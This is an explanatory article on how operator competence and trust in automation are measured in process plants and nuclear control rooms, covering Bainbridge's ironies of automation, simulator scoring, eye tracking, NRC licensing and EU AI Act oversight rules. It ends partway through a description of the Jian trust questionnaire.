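# Measuring operator competence and trust in automated industrial systems, and the effects of fatigue and training

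## The operator's job in an automated plant

Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and rail control centres run mostly on automatic control. A few people in a control room watch the process on screens, adjust its targets and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this supervisory control, and the people who do it operators. Companies and regulators want to know whether operators could handle an emergency that may come once in a career, whether they trust the automation more than its record justifies, and how much tiredness or lack of practice impairs them. Researchers can't measure any of this directly, so they infer it from tests, questionnaires, simulator runs and watching people work, though each method misses something.

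### A shift at the panel

A continuous process plant runs day and night, with operators working in shifts. Control loops make most of the adjustments that keep it steady. For example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. A large chemical plant has thousands of these loops. Control-room operators change set points, follow trends and talk to field operators, who walk the plant and can hear a pump or smell a leak. When a reading leaves its permitted range, an alarm sounds. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out the principle that every alarm should have a defined response and should come early enough for the operator to complete that response before the condition escalates.

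Suppose a drain valve on a feed tank no longer shuts tight. Liquid escapes, the level dips, and the controller opens the inlet a little wider to make up the loss. The screen shows the level at its set point, so nothing looks wrong. The leak grows for hours, until the inlet is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Then the level falls, the low-level alarm sounds, and the pump downstream will run dry in a few minutes. In that time the operator has to work out whether the cause is a leak, a blocked inlet or a faulty sensor, and take the action that cause requires.

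Instruments do mislead people in this way. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where an explosion and fires broke out in July 1994, the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The screens gave no proper overview of the process, and the large number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

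Some upsets build over many hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's accident investigation report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), lists an alarm flood, meaning more alarms than the operators can deal with, among its safety issues. The Board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the incident, an average of more than 50 every ten minutes. AIHA (2024), an American association of workplace health specialists, reported in its account of the investigation that people can respond to about ten in that time. In the worst ten minutes there were 281. Water had begun to collect in the naphtha units almost a day before the fire. Several vessels overfilled, two employees released the contents of one to the ground, and the resulting vapour cloud caught fire, causing fatal injuries.

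### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why this job is hard is *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She reasoned about process plants using other people's studies as support, and reported no experiment of her own.

The operator's job consists of the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be specified. The remaining tasks may have little to do with one another, but they amount to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

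Operators need skill to take over control from an automated system. In the studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must switch abruptly from monitoring to control has no time to do this. Operators have to take over when something is wrong, and the work then requires more skill than usual.

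Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an alarm system to keep watch, and someone has to notice when that system fails. Where engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and on more evidence than a person, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge also described the problem illustrated by the leaking-valve example, in which automatic control hides a fault by compensating for it until the trend is too late to correct.

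Engineers automate the easy parts of the work and leave the hard parts to people, who lose the practice that the easy parts gave them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

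Field studies have challenged the vigilance step most. Roth, then at Westinghouse's research centre, described the common assumption that normal operation is placid and resembles a vigilance task, and a study of how operators actually monitor two Canadian nuclear plants. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* reports that these operators found it harder to pick out what mattered from a noisy background than to spot a faint signal against a quiet one, and that they had developed their own strategies for filtering out the noise. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that eleven operators in a more automated plant, observed for about 88 hours, actively managed their workload to keep it within bounds. Designers still face the argument about takeovers, though, because running a plant that is working normally gives operators little practice at handling a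 malfunction.

### Four stages, and the degree of automation

Researchers comparing automated systems need a way to describe how much of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the usual framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, any of which a machine can take over.

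| Stage | What the machine does about the leaking valve | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measures the tank level and sounds an alarm when it is low | Finds the cause, decides, acts |
| Analysing | Compares inflow, outflow and level, and reports a probable leak at the drain valve | Checks the diagnosis, decides, acts |
| Choosing | Recommends closing an isolation valve and switching to a spare line | Accepts or refuses the advice, acts |
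| Acting | Closes the isolation valve, opens the spare line and reports afterwards | Notices if any of this was wrong |

The automatic repair in the last row restores the flow, but a fitter still has to replace the valve. The level of automation can also vary within a stage. At the choosing stage, software may list several options, recommend one, or go ahead unless the operator objects.

The degree of automation combines stage and level. If two systems are otherwise alike, the one that extends to a later stage, or does more within a stage, has the higher degree. The degree gives only a rank order, so it does not show whether the step from alarm to diagnosis is as large as the step from diagnosis to repair. Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked, such as one that diagnoses thoroughly but gives no advice and one that diagnoses crudely but adds a rough list of actions. Researchers use the ranking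 mainly to study whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more.

A decision aid is software that works at the analysing or choosing stage, by diagnosing a fault or recommending an action. Plants had such aids long before the current generation of AI. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast its behaviour and compute adjustments. Real-time optimisation recalculates the most profitable set points at intervals. In many plants, an operator checks the proposed changes before they take effect.

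As of 2026, AI helps mainly in the same two stages. A model trained on a plant's own history can flag an odd combination of flow, pressure and valve position while every single reading is still within its band. In the example, it could catch the leak during the hours when the level looks normal. A language model can match the symptoms to old shift logs and draft a list of steps from the written procedures. But no engineer wrote down the rule behind a learned diagnosis, so the operator has no rule to check it against. Bainbridge had already argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Learned diagnoses break this condition. She added that an operator who follows advice gets no practice in working things out.

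### Telling a leak from noise

Researchers score an alarm, a decision aid and a human watcher in the same way, with terms from signal detection theory. If there is a leak and the alarm sounds, that is a hit; if it stays silent, a miss. An alarm without a leak is a false alarm, and silence without a leak is a correct rejection. Two properties of the detector produce these outcomes. Sensitivity is how well it separates leaks from ordinary fluctuation. The response criterion is how much evidence it requires before it responds. With H for the proportion of leaks that trigger the alarm and F for the proportion of leak-free checks that do so,

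sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along the normal curve.

An alarm might detect leaks by comparing the tank's inflow with its outflow. Without a leak, the discrepancy varies around zero; with a leak, it varies just as widely around a point two standard deviations higher. An alarm threshold of one standard deviation catches 84 per cent of leaks (hits) and sounds on 16 per cent of leak-free checks (false alarms). Raising the threshold to two standard deviations cuts false alarms to 2.3 per cent, but also cuts hits to 50 per cent. The criterion rises from 0 to 1, so the alarm sounds less often, but d′, which measures how well it distinguishes a leak from noise, stays at 2.

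The problem is worse when leaks are rare. If one check in a thousand coincides with a leak, 100,000 checks at the lower threshold yield 84 hits and almost 16,000 false alarms. The higher threshold yields 50 hits and about 2,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 46 is real. An operator who responds slowly to these alarms may be behaving sensibly.

The same scoring method applies when operators judge a decision aid's advice, with wrong advice as the signal to detect. If a trainer counted only the wrong recommendations that operators caught, an operator who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

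### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, such as when the same operator is tested on two similar days or two assessors watch the same simulator run. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Bainbridge's example of the plant log shows how a measure can be reliable without being valid. Managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Any two auditors would count the same entries, but the count would not be a valid measure of attention. Poor reliability also limits validity. If two administrations of a test correlate at only 0.5, the test's correlation with anything else should not exceed about 0.7, the square root of 0.5.

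A measure can also be valid for one group and not for another. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, gave 20 professional reactor operators and 20 nuclear engineering students six scenarios each on a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a plant. Higher workload ratings went with more errors across all participants, with a correlation of 0.44, and among the students alone, at 0.49. Among the operators the correlation was only 0.17, too weak to tell from chance. This may be partly because operators made fewer errors (0.006 per task, against 0.009 for students) and gave lower ratings, which left less variation for a correlation to detect. Even so, the result for operators is the relevant one for a plant that wants to use the ratings to warn of errors.

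Figures like these can mix two patterns. People who find the work heavy may make more errors than people who find it light, perhaps because they know it less well. The same person may also make more errors when the work feels heavier. Either pattern can exist without the other. The significance levels that Park and colleagues reported are consistent with a calculation over all 120 scenario runs in each group, which mixes the two. A company choosing whom to hire needs to know how people differ, but a supervisor deciding during a night shift whether to relieve an operator needs to know how that person changes, which requires repeated measurements of the same operator.

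### Students, licensed crews and working control rooms

Much of the evidence on automation comes from students using microworlds. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) explain the practical reasons in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, written for the US nuclear regulator. Full-scale simulators are expensive and usually busy with training, and licensed operators are few and hard to release. Students are plentiful, and a researcher can assign them to conditions at random and give each the same fault at the same second. Because students don't know the plant, Hughes and colleagues kept to tasks that follow a rule or need a simple skill: checking an instrument, watching a reading for change, and operating a control. Such a study can measure how fast people notice the low-level alarm on the leaking tank, but it can't show how an experienced operator works out why the alarm sounded.

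In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) used data from the same programme to test whether novices can stand in for experts. 71 students and 18 expert operators used the same touchscreen simulator, and their ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, the most popular workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly. On a second questionnaire, the experts reported significantly lower demand on three scales, two spatial and one concerning visual timing. Lin and colleagues still concluded that trained novices can stand in for experts, but with only 18 experts, the study could easily have missed other real differences. Another 30 experts used a full-scale simulator with conventional panels, and 12 of them rated their overall workload as high, compared with one of the 18 experts on the touchscreen simulator. The full-scale group also followed a realistic emergency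 procedure of 69 steps, while the touchscreen group had 12 steps, so the difference in workload cannot be attributed to the panels alone.

Full-scale simulators with professional crews come closest to a real upset because the whole team works through the full procedure and has a fault to diagnose, but researchers have less control over what happens. Crews take different routes to an equally good outcome, as Hughes and colleagues noted, which makes averages hard to interpret. With few crews, only large effects show up. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. Some research falls between full-scale simulators and simple tasks. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested expert participants on a complex simulation of rail signalling at three levels of automation, because most earlier work had used simple tasks and inexperienced people.

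Researchers disagree about how much realism matters in experiments on automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the drawbacks of higher automation that simpler experiments had led them to expect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction.

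Field observation is the only one of these methods that includes real consequences, colleagues and night shifts. It revealed the monitoring strategies that laboratory researchers had not thought to look for. But the observer cannot control what happens in the plant. The 88 hours of observation in the automated nuclear plant come to about one shift per operator. A fault that occurs once in ten years has about a one in a thousand chance of occurring in that time.

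## Competence: what an operator must be able to do, and how it is tested

Competence is the ability to do a job to a required standard, including in rare and abnormal situations. The standard depends on the job, so an operator may be competent to run a tank farm but not a distillation column.

Companies often judge competence by qualifications, experience and confidence, which are easier to record than competence itself. A qualification shows that someone met a standard on the day of the test. Experience is counted in years, but an operator who monitors an automated process can lose skill as the years add up, as Bainbridge describes. Confidence is the operator's own estimate of their competence, and someone who has never dealt with a fault has little to base it on.

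A single good performance is weak evidence of competence because it mixes ability with luck. Suppose one operator can handle nine faults in ten and another only seven in ten. On a simulator test with one fault, they pass 90 and 70 per cent of the time. If the test has three different faults and the operator must handle all of them, the stronger operator passes 73 per cent of the time and the weaker one 34 per cent. The longer test separates them better, but it also fails the stronger operator about one time in four.

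The work calls on at least three different abilities. In the example of the leaking feed tank, the operator may have to hold the level steady by hand, which takes a feel for how far and how fast the tank responds to the inlet valve. Someone also has to diagnose the fault. And if a decision aid reports a blocked inlet, the operator has to see that this is wrong, because the inflow reading is high and a blockage would make it low. A test of one ability is poor evidence about the others, since an engineer who has never worked a panel might spot the contradiction but still make the level swing, while an operator skilled at manual control might accept the wrong diagnosis.

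### The operator who depends on the aid

Suppose an operator always follows the aid's diagnosis and cannot diagnose anything without it. The aid diagnoses 98 per cent of faults correctly. In an assessment of 20 faults with the aid available, this operator has a 67 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of a perfect score.

Whether the operator is competent depends on what the job requires when the aid fails. Nobody can run a refinery without instruments, so needing them is not considered incompetence. An operator who cannot run the unit without the aid, but can shut it down safely, may meet the standard for a narrowly defined job if the plant's rule is to shut down whenever the aid stops working, but does not meet it if the rule is to continue by hand.

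A dead screen is obvious, but a wrong diagnosis from the aid looks like a right one, and an operator who cannot diagnose the fault independently has little to check it against. Such an operator is not competent for any job that includes checking the aid, however good their record. To test for this, an assessor has to remove the aid in some runs and make it wrong in others, mixed in with runs where it is right.

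There is a case for testing the operator and the aid together, since they run the plant together. Their joint score is the right one for forecasting how well the plant will usually cope. It is much less useful for deciding who needs training, and a software update can change it overnight even if the operator's skill stays the same.

### Written tests, oral questions and instructor ratings

Written tests measure what operators know. They are cheap, two markers will agree on the score, and an examiner can cover far more of the plant in 75 questions than in an afternoon on a simulator. Their weakness is that the questions tell candidates which information is relevant. For example, "The level is falling and the inlet is fully open; what is the likely cause?" gives the candidate the two readings that matter, which an operator in the control room has to pick out from hundreds.

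Oral questions can show whether an operator understood a task they performed correctly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactor operators, provides for this in its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Revision 12, 2021). An examiner may fail an applicant on a correctly completed task if the applicant's answers to follow-up questions reveal a severely deficient understanding of the system.

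Instructors watching a simulator run can judge things that no instrument logs, such as whether an operator dealt with the most serious alarm first or gave a colleague a clear instruction. But the rating depends on the instructor, who may know the trainee and already have an opinion of them. The NRC warns its examiners to separate what they believe about an applicant's ability from what the applicant does in the test. It also requires them to set performance limits in advance for the most important tasks, and gives an example of a bad one: "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump." An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet this standard, so it needs a lower limit, below which the examiner counts the task as failed.

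Assessors may have no agreed limits to start from when equipment is new. Boring, Joe and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* that there were no standard, predefined measures of whether operators interacted satisfactorily with the digital systems that nuclear plants were installing.

### Scoring what happened to the process

A simulator records every temperature, pressure and valve position, so an assessor can also score the operator by what happened to the plant. The crudest score is whether the operator saved the plant. Iqbal and Srinivasan proposed two finer scores for chemical plants in *Simulator based performance metrics to estimate reliability of control room operators*.

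The margin-of-failure, which they also call margin-to-failure, measures how close the process came to an automatic shutdown:

margin = shutdown limit − highest value reached

For a variable that is dangerous when low, the subtraction is reversed. If several variables matter for safety, the plant's margin is the smallest of their margins after conversion to a common scale.

The available time measures how much of the allowed time the operator left unused:

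available time = time allowed before shutdown − response time

The response time runs from the first alarm until every variable is back within its normal limits.

In the leaking tank example, with invented numbers, the level normally stands at 60 per cent and the plant shuts down at 20. The operator isolates the leak when the level has dropped to 32 per cent, leaving a margin of 12 points. Dividing by the 40 points between normal and shutdown gives 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the operator had 300 seconds and needed 210, the available time is 90 seconds, or 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another operator might finish with a scaled margin of 0.05. A pass-or-fail score would treat the two operators alike, but Iqbal and Srinivasan would class the second result as a near miss.

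The scores were tested on 128 students from two Indian institutes, each playing the operator of a simulated ethanol plant. Ethene and water react in a stirred tank, and coolant in a jacket around the tank removes the heat they give off. In the scenario described, the temperature sensor froze, so the controller kept adjusting the coolant in response to a reading that no longer changed. The participant had five minutes to find the cause and bring the plant back to normal. All participants had studied the same manual and watched the same video.

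Iqbal and Srinivasan classed 76 of the students as novices and 52 as experts. The novices had never taken part in an experiment of this kind, while the experts had used this simulator before, though not necessarily with the same fault. Of the novices, 32 (42 per cent) saved the plant, against 28 of the experts (54 per cent). The difference is in the expected direction, but if the two groups were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. One success is also weak evidence of which group a person came from. If the groups were the same size, learning that someone had saved the plant would raise the probability that they were an expert from 50 to 56 per cent.

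The finer scores also favoured the experts, who tended to keep the reactor further from its shutdown temperature for a given available time. Their margins were also less spread out, at 0.60 units against 0.71 for novices. In both groups, people who finished quickly tended to keep a larger margin. One novice used about a fifth of the allowed time and ended with a margin of 0.74. But Iqbal and Srinivasan calculated these scores only for the 60 participants who succeeded. That leaves out the other 68, more than half the sample, whom a trainer would most want to know about.

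The scoring rules also reflect a judgment about what good operation is. A participant who could not find the cause could trigger an emergency shutdown, but Iqbal and Srinivasan counted that as a failure, the same as letting the reactor reach its limit. On a real plant, the company may want operators to shut down a reactor when they can't find the cause. Available time has a similar bias, since an operator who spends 30 seconds confirming a diagnosis before acting gets a worse score than one who guesses correctly.

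Iqbal and Srinivasan suggest that a company could also compute both scores from its records of past incidents. These records would cover real operators and real consequences. But if a sensor froze, as in their scenario, the log would contain the frozen value, whereas a simulator records the true reactor temperature. The margin calculated from the log would then be wrong unless a second instrument was working.

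More generally, process scores don't show why an operator performed poorly. A small margin may mean that the operator noticed the problem late, took too long to diagnose it, or knew what to do but did it clumsily. Each of these calls for different training, but the temperature curve looks much the same in all three cases.

### Where operators look

Researchers use eye tracking to try to find out what happens during that delay. The tracker shines infrared light on the eye and follows the reflection with a camera. *Measuring Human Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Kovesdi, Rice and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual measures. A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot. Dwell is the total time the gaze stays within an area of interest, such as one gauge. Time to first fixation is how long a person takes to look at something after an event begins.

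With these measures a trainer can tell an operator who never looked at the inflow reading from one who looked and misread it, which would be hard to do from a log of valve movements. This assumes that attention follows the eyes, but people can look at a number without taking it in, as in Bainbridge's example of the plant log. An operator may also fixate on a reading for a long time either because it is important or because it is hard to read.

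Some measures compare where operators look with where they should look. The fixation-to-importance ratio divides an area's share of attention by its importance to the task. If the inflow reading carries 40 per cent of the importance and gets 20 per cent of the fixations, the ratio is 0.5, and the operator is neglecting it. Kovesdi and colleagues recommend using the number of fixations along with their duration, because duration alone does not distinguish importance from difficulty. The ratio can be no more accurate than the judgement of how important each reading is.

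Other measures describe the order of looking. Fixation transition entropy expresses how unpredictable the next fixation is, given the present one:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of gaze movements that start from area i, and pᵢⱼ is the proportion of those that go to area j. The result is in bits. Suppose an operator watches three displays (tank level, inflow and outflow) and looks away from each ten times.

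| Where the gaze goes next | Calculation for each display | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five times to each of the other two | −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) | 1.00 bit |
| Nine times to the next display in a loop, once to the other | −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) | 0.47 bits |
| Always to the next display in the loop | −(1 log₂ 1) | 0 bits |

The three displays have the same pattern and equal weight, so the overall entropy equals the value for any one of them.

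In theory, a trainee who doesn't know what causes what will search all over the screen, while one who does will go straight from the symptom to the likely cause and back. In experiments on repeated control-room tasks, entropy fell as participants came to understand the disturbances and stayed high in those who failed to revise a wrong idea of what was happening.

Low entropy does not prove understanding, though. An operator who only looks back and forth between a frozen temperature reading and the alarm list has an entropy of zero but is making no progress. Entropy also tends to come out too low when it is calculated from few gaze movements, so an operator who solves the problem quickly will look more orderly partly because the recording is shorter.

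In *Objective Assessment of Operator Training Using Correspondence Analysis*, Srinivasan, Srinivasan and Shahab (2021) used a different method, correspondence analysis, to find out whether trainees looked at the right things. Ten participants repeatedly worked through six disturbances on a simulated ethanol plant. Together they completed 486 tasks, 81 for each disturbance, or about eight rounds per person. Correspondence analysis turns a table of how often people looked at each display during each disturbance into a map. A small angle between the directions of a disturbance and a display on the map means that the participant looked at that display disproportionately often during that disturbance.

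For a participant whom Srinivasan and colleagues describe as typical, the angle between one disturbance and its relevant displays shrank from 57 degrees in the first trial to 0.9 in the last. This person had learned that the problem was in the coolant flow and looked there. The distance between the panel showing trends over time and the centre of the map fell from 1.72 to 0.06, which the researchers took to mean that the participant had come to value the panel in every disturbance. That is plausible, but a display that someone looked at equally rarely in every disturbance would also be near the centre, so the map needs checking against the raw counts.

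None of this yet shows that gaze predicts how someone will perform later. Srinivasan and colleagues found that participants' gaze changed as they practised the same six disturbances. A supervisor who could already see that a trainee was getting faster might learn little more from the eye tracker. To test prediction, researchers would have to record gaze at the end of training and bring the same people back for a fault they had never seen. They could then check whether training results and gaze scores together predicted performance better than training results alone.

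An earlier finding makes that experiment worth doing. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, members of the group reported in 2016 that many operators who dealt successfully with an abnormal situation had looked around the screen much as the unsuccessful ones did. Those operators may have been lucky, and their eye-tracking results may have been a sign that they would fail next time. Alternatively, there may be several good ways to look at a screen, and the measure captures only some of them. Only the same operators' results on a later fault could distinguish between these explanations.

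Eye tracking is also harder outside the laboratory. A tracker fixed below a monitor works only while the operator stays in front of it. Control-room crews walk about, so they have to wear tracking glasses. A researcher then has to match each fixation to the right gauge by hand, in scenarios that can last two hours. The glasses that Kovesdi and colleagues describe are accurate to half a degree, which is about 5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away and 27 millimetres on a panel three metres away. At three metres, a researcher may be able to tell only which group of instruments the operator looked at. Bifocals, long eyelashes and mascara can all interfere with tracking. Some glasses also narrow the wearer's peripheral vision, which may change the behaviour being recorded.

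### The nuclear licensing examination

The most formal test of operator competence is the NRC's licensing test for U.S. power reactor operators. It combines most of the older methods, and applicants must pass every part.

| Part | What the applicant does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | 75 questions in six hours; senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more, with nine hours in total | 80 per cent overall, and 70 per cent on the senior questions |
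| Walkthrough | 15 separate tasks, most of them in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant | 12 of the 15, with a separate minimum for administrative tasks |
| Simulator test | Two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes, as part of a crew | More than 1.8 out of 3 in every competency, and no more than one critical failure |

(Operators upgrading to a senior licence do ten walkthrough tasks.)

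The NRC draws the topics for the written exam at random from a catalogue of knowledge and abilities, so that applicants can't predict them. In four to six of a new applicant's walkthrough tasks, a complication forces the applicant to switch to an alternative route through the procedure. This guards against people who have memorised a sequence of steps.

Examiners grade reactor operators on a simulator in four competencies: diagnosing events, using procedures, operating controls, and communicating. Each competency has three rating factors, and each factor starts at 3 points. Except in communication, which is graded more leniently, examiners deduct one point for an ordinary error and two for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable automatic shutdown. They deduct three for failing a critical task, meaning one on which the safety of the plant or the public depends. They deduct the points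 even if a colleague corrects the mistake, because the crew's success would otherwise hide the applicant's error. A competency's grade is the weighted average of its factor scores. An applicant can pass with a communication grade between 1.0 and 1.8 if every other competency reaches 2.0.

One of the twelve factors deals explicitly with automation. The examiner asks whether the applicant showed "the ability to take MANUAL CONTROL of automatic functions when appropriate." This factor has a weight of 0.33 within the competency of operating controls. An applicant who scored zero on it and full marks on the other two factors would get 3 × 0.34 + 3 × 0.33 + 0 × 0.33 = 2.01, which is above the pass mark. An examiner who thought the lapse was serious enough could still recommend failing the applicant, with written agreement from the NRC's licensing office.

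Other parts of the test assess supervision less directly. Applicants must verify that signals match the condition of the plant. The scenarios include failed instruments, which can make an automatic controller respond in the wrong direction. Taking manual control of a safety system can count as a critical task, but only if the system should have started automatically and did not. The NRC also favours faults that worsen gradually, such as a small leak that grows, because examiners learn more from a crew's response to these than from its response to a sudden break.

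The examination gives little attention to routine supervision. The NRC advises leaving out events that require only acknowledging alarms and verifying that the automation did its job, unless they set up something else, because they give the examiner almost nothing to grade. It also advises against long gaps between events, since applicants expect something to happen and waiting puts them under stress. These reasons make sense in an examination, but the result is a test of whether people can respond to trouble when they know it is coming, not whether they would notice a slow leak in the sixth hour of a quiet night. None of the rating factors, twelve for reactor operators and twenty for senior reactor operators, covers whether an applicant rejects wrong advice from a decision aid.

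It is hard to establish how well examination marks predict performance in a real emergency. The NRC licenses only people who pass, so no failed applicants run reactors for comparison, and few of those who pass will ever face a serious accident. The main argument for the examination is that examiners take its content from an analysis of the job and test applicants on their own plant or a simulator of it. A licence lasts six years, and operators are tested again during that time because skills fade. Companies can propose other ways of examining operators, and the NRC has interim guidance for its staff on reviewing these proposals.

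### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, across many kinds of work. Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to act on wrong machine advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

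These abilities come close to the third one in the leaking-tank example, judging when the automation is wrong. But the Act does not define competence or say how to test it. It sets no pass mark, lists no faults to practise and does not require employers to test the overseer with wrong output. An employer could point to a course certificate, and an inspector would have no standard in the articles for judging it insufficient.

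The duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. Machinery is an exception, because the high-risk requirements for AI in machines will move into the separate machinery regulation, according to a commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

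Many decision aids in control rooms may never come under these duties. The critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. This can include AI in a power station, but AI in a chemical plant would usually have to qualify on other grounds, such as being a safety component of pressure equipment. The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience are excluded. Software that recalculates the most profitable set points would therefore be excluded. Whether an aid that diagnoses leaks is excluded depends on what the vendor says it is for.

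A weaker duty already applies to AI systems of every kind. From 2025 the Act required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it sensibly. The amended Article 4 instead requires organisations to take measures to help develop that literacy.

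## Trust: what it is and what questionnaires capture

An operator who can diagnose a leak may still accept a decision aid's wrong diagnosis without checking it, or ignore a correct one. Researchers often try to explain both errors by the operator's trust in the aid. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most of those who study AI use this definition. Someone who rates an aid in an online survey has no plant at risk, so it is debatable how far their answers measure trust.

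Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does, and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator might trust a leak-detecting aid because it found the last nine leaks, because it compares inflow with outflow, which is a sensible way to find leaks, or because its designers meant it for this kind of tank. Trust that rests on performance alone is fragile. If a faulty flow meter makes the aid report a leak that isn't there, an operator who knows only the aid's record will think the aid has started to go wrong, while one who knows how it works can attribute the false alarm to the meter and go on trusting the aid when the meters are sound.

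Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Operators who trust it too much may accept a wrong diagnosis without checking it, and those who trust it too little may reject a correct one.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Suppose an operator no longer trusts an aid that has twice sent them to the wrong valve. The low-level alarm sounds. The pump will run dry in three minutes, and tracing the fault without the aid takes ten, so the operator does what the aid recommends. A log of valve movements would show reliance, a questionnaire would show distrust, and both would be accurate. Lee and See mention the reverse case, an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what the operator intends to do, and the operator acts on that intention only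 if the situation allows.

Trustworthiness is how well the aid does its job. Propensity to trust is the general readiness to trust machines that a person has before encountering the aid. Self-confidence is the operator's belief that they could do the work by hand. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reviews laboratory studies of a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people tended to take manual control when they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. A beginner with little confidence in an aid may therefore still follow it, because they have even less confidence in themselves.

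These attitudes can differ in the same people. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours of flying crewed aircraft rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy than those with fewer hours did, but the survey found no difference between the groups in general propensity to trust automation. With so few people, it could have missed a modest difference in propensity.

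General tendencies also do not reliably predict who will miss a failure. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, and low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. A plant that used such a questionnaire to screen out complacent applicants might reject the people who are better at catching failures.

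### How the Jian scale works

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. They collected words that describe trust and distrust, and participants rated how closely each word was related to either idea. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups similar items, to find the main themes, and wrote 12 statements from them. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable," although the last one, "I am familiar with the system," mentions only familiarity.

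Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12:

trust score = [sum of the 7 trust ratings + sum of (8 − rating) for the 5 distrust statements] ÷ 12

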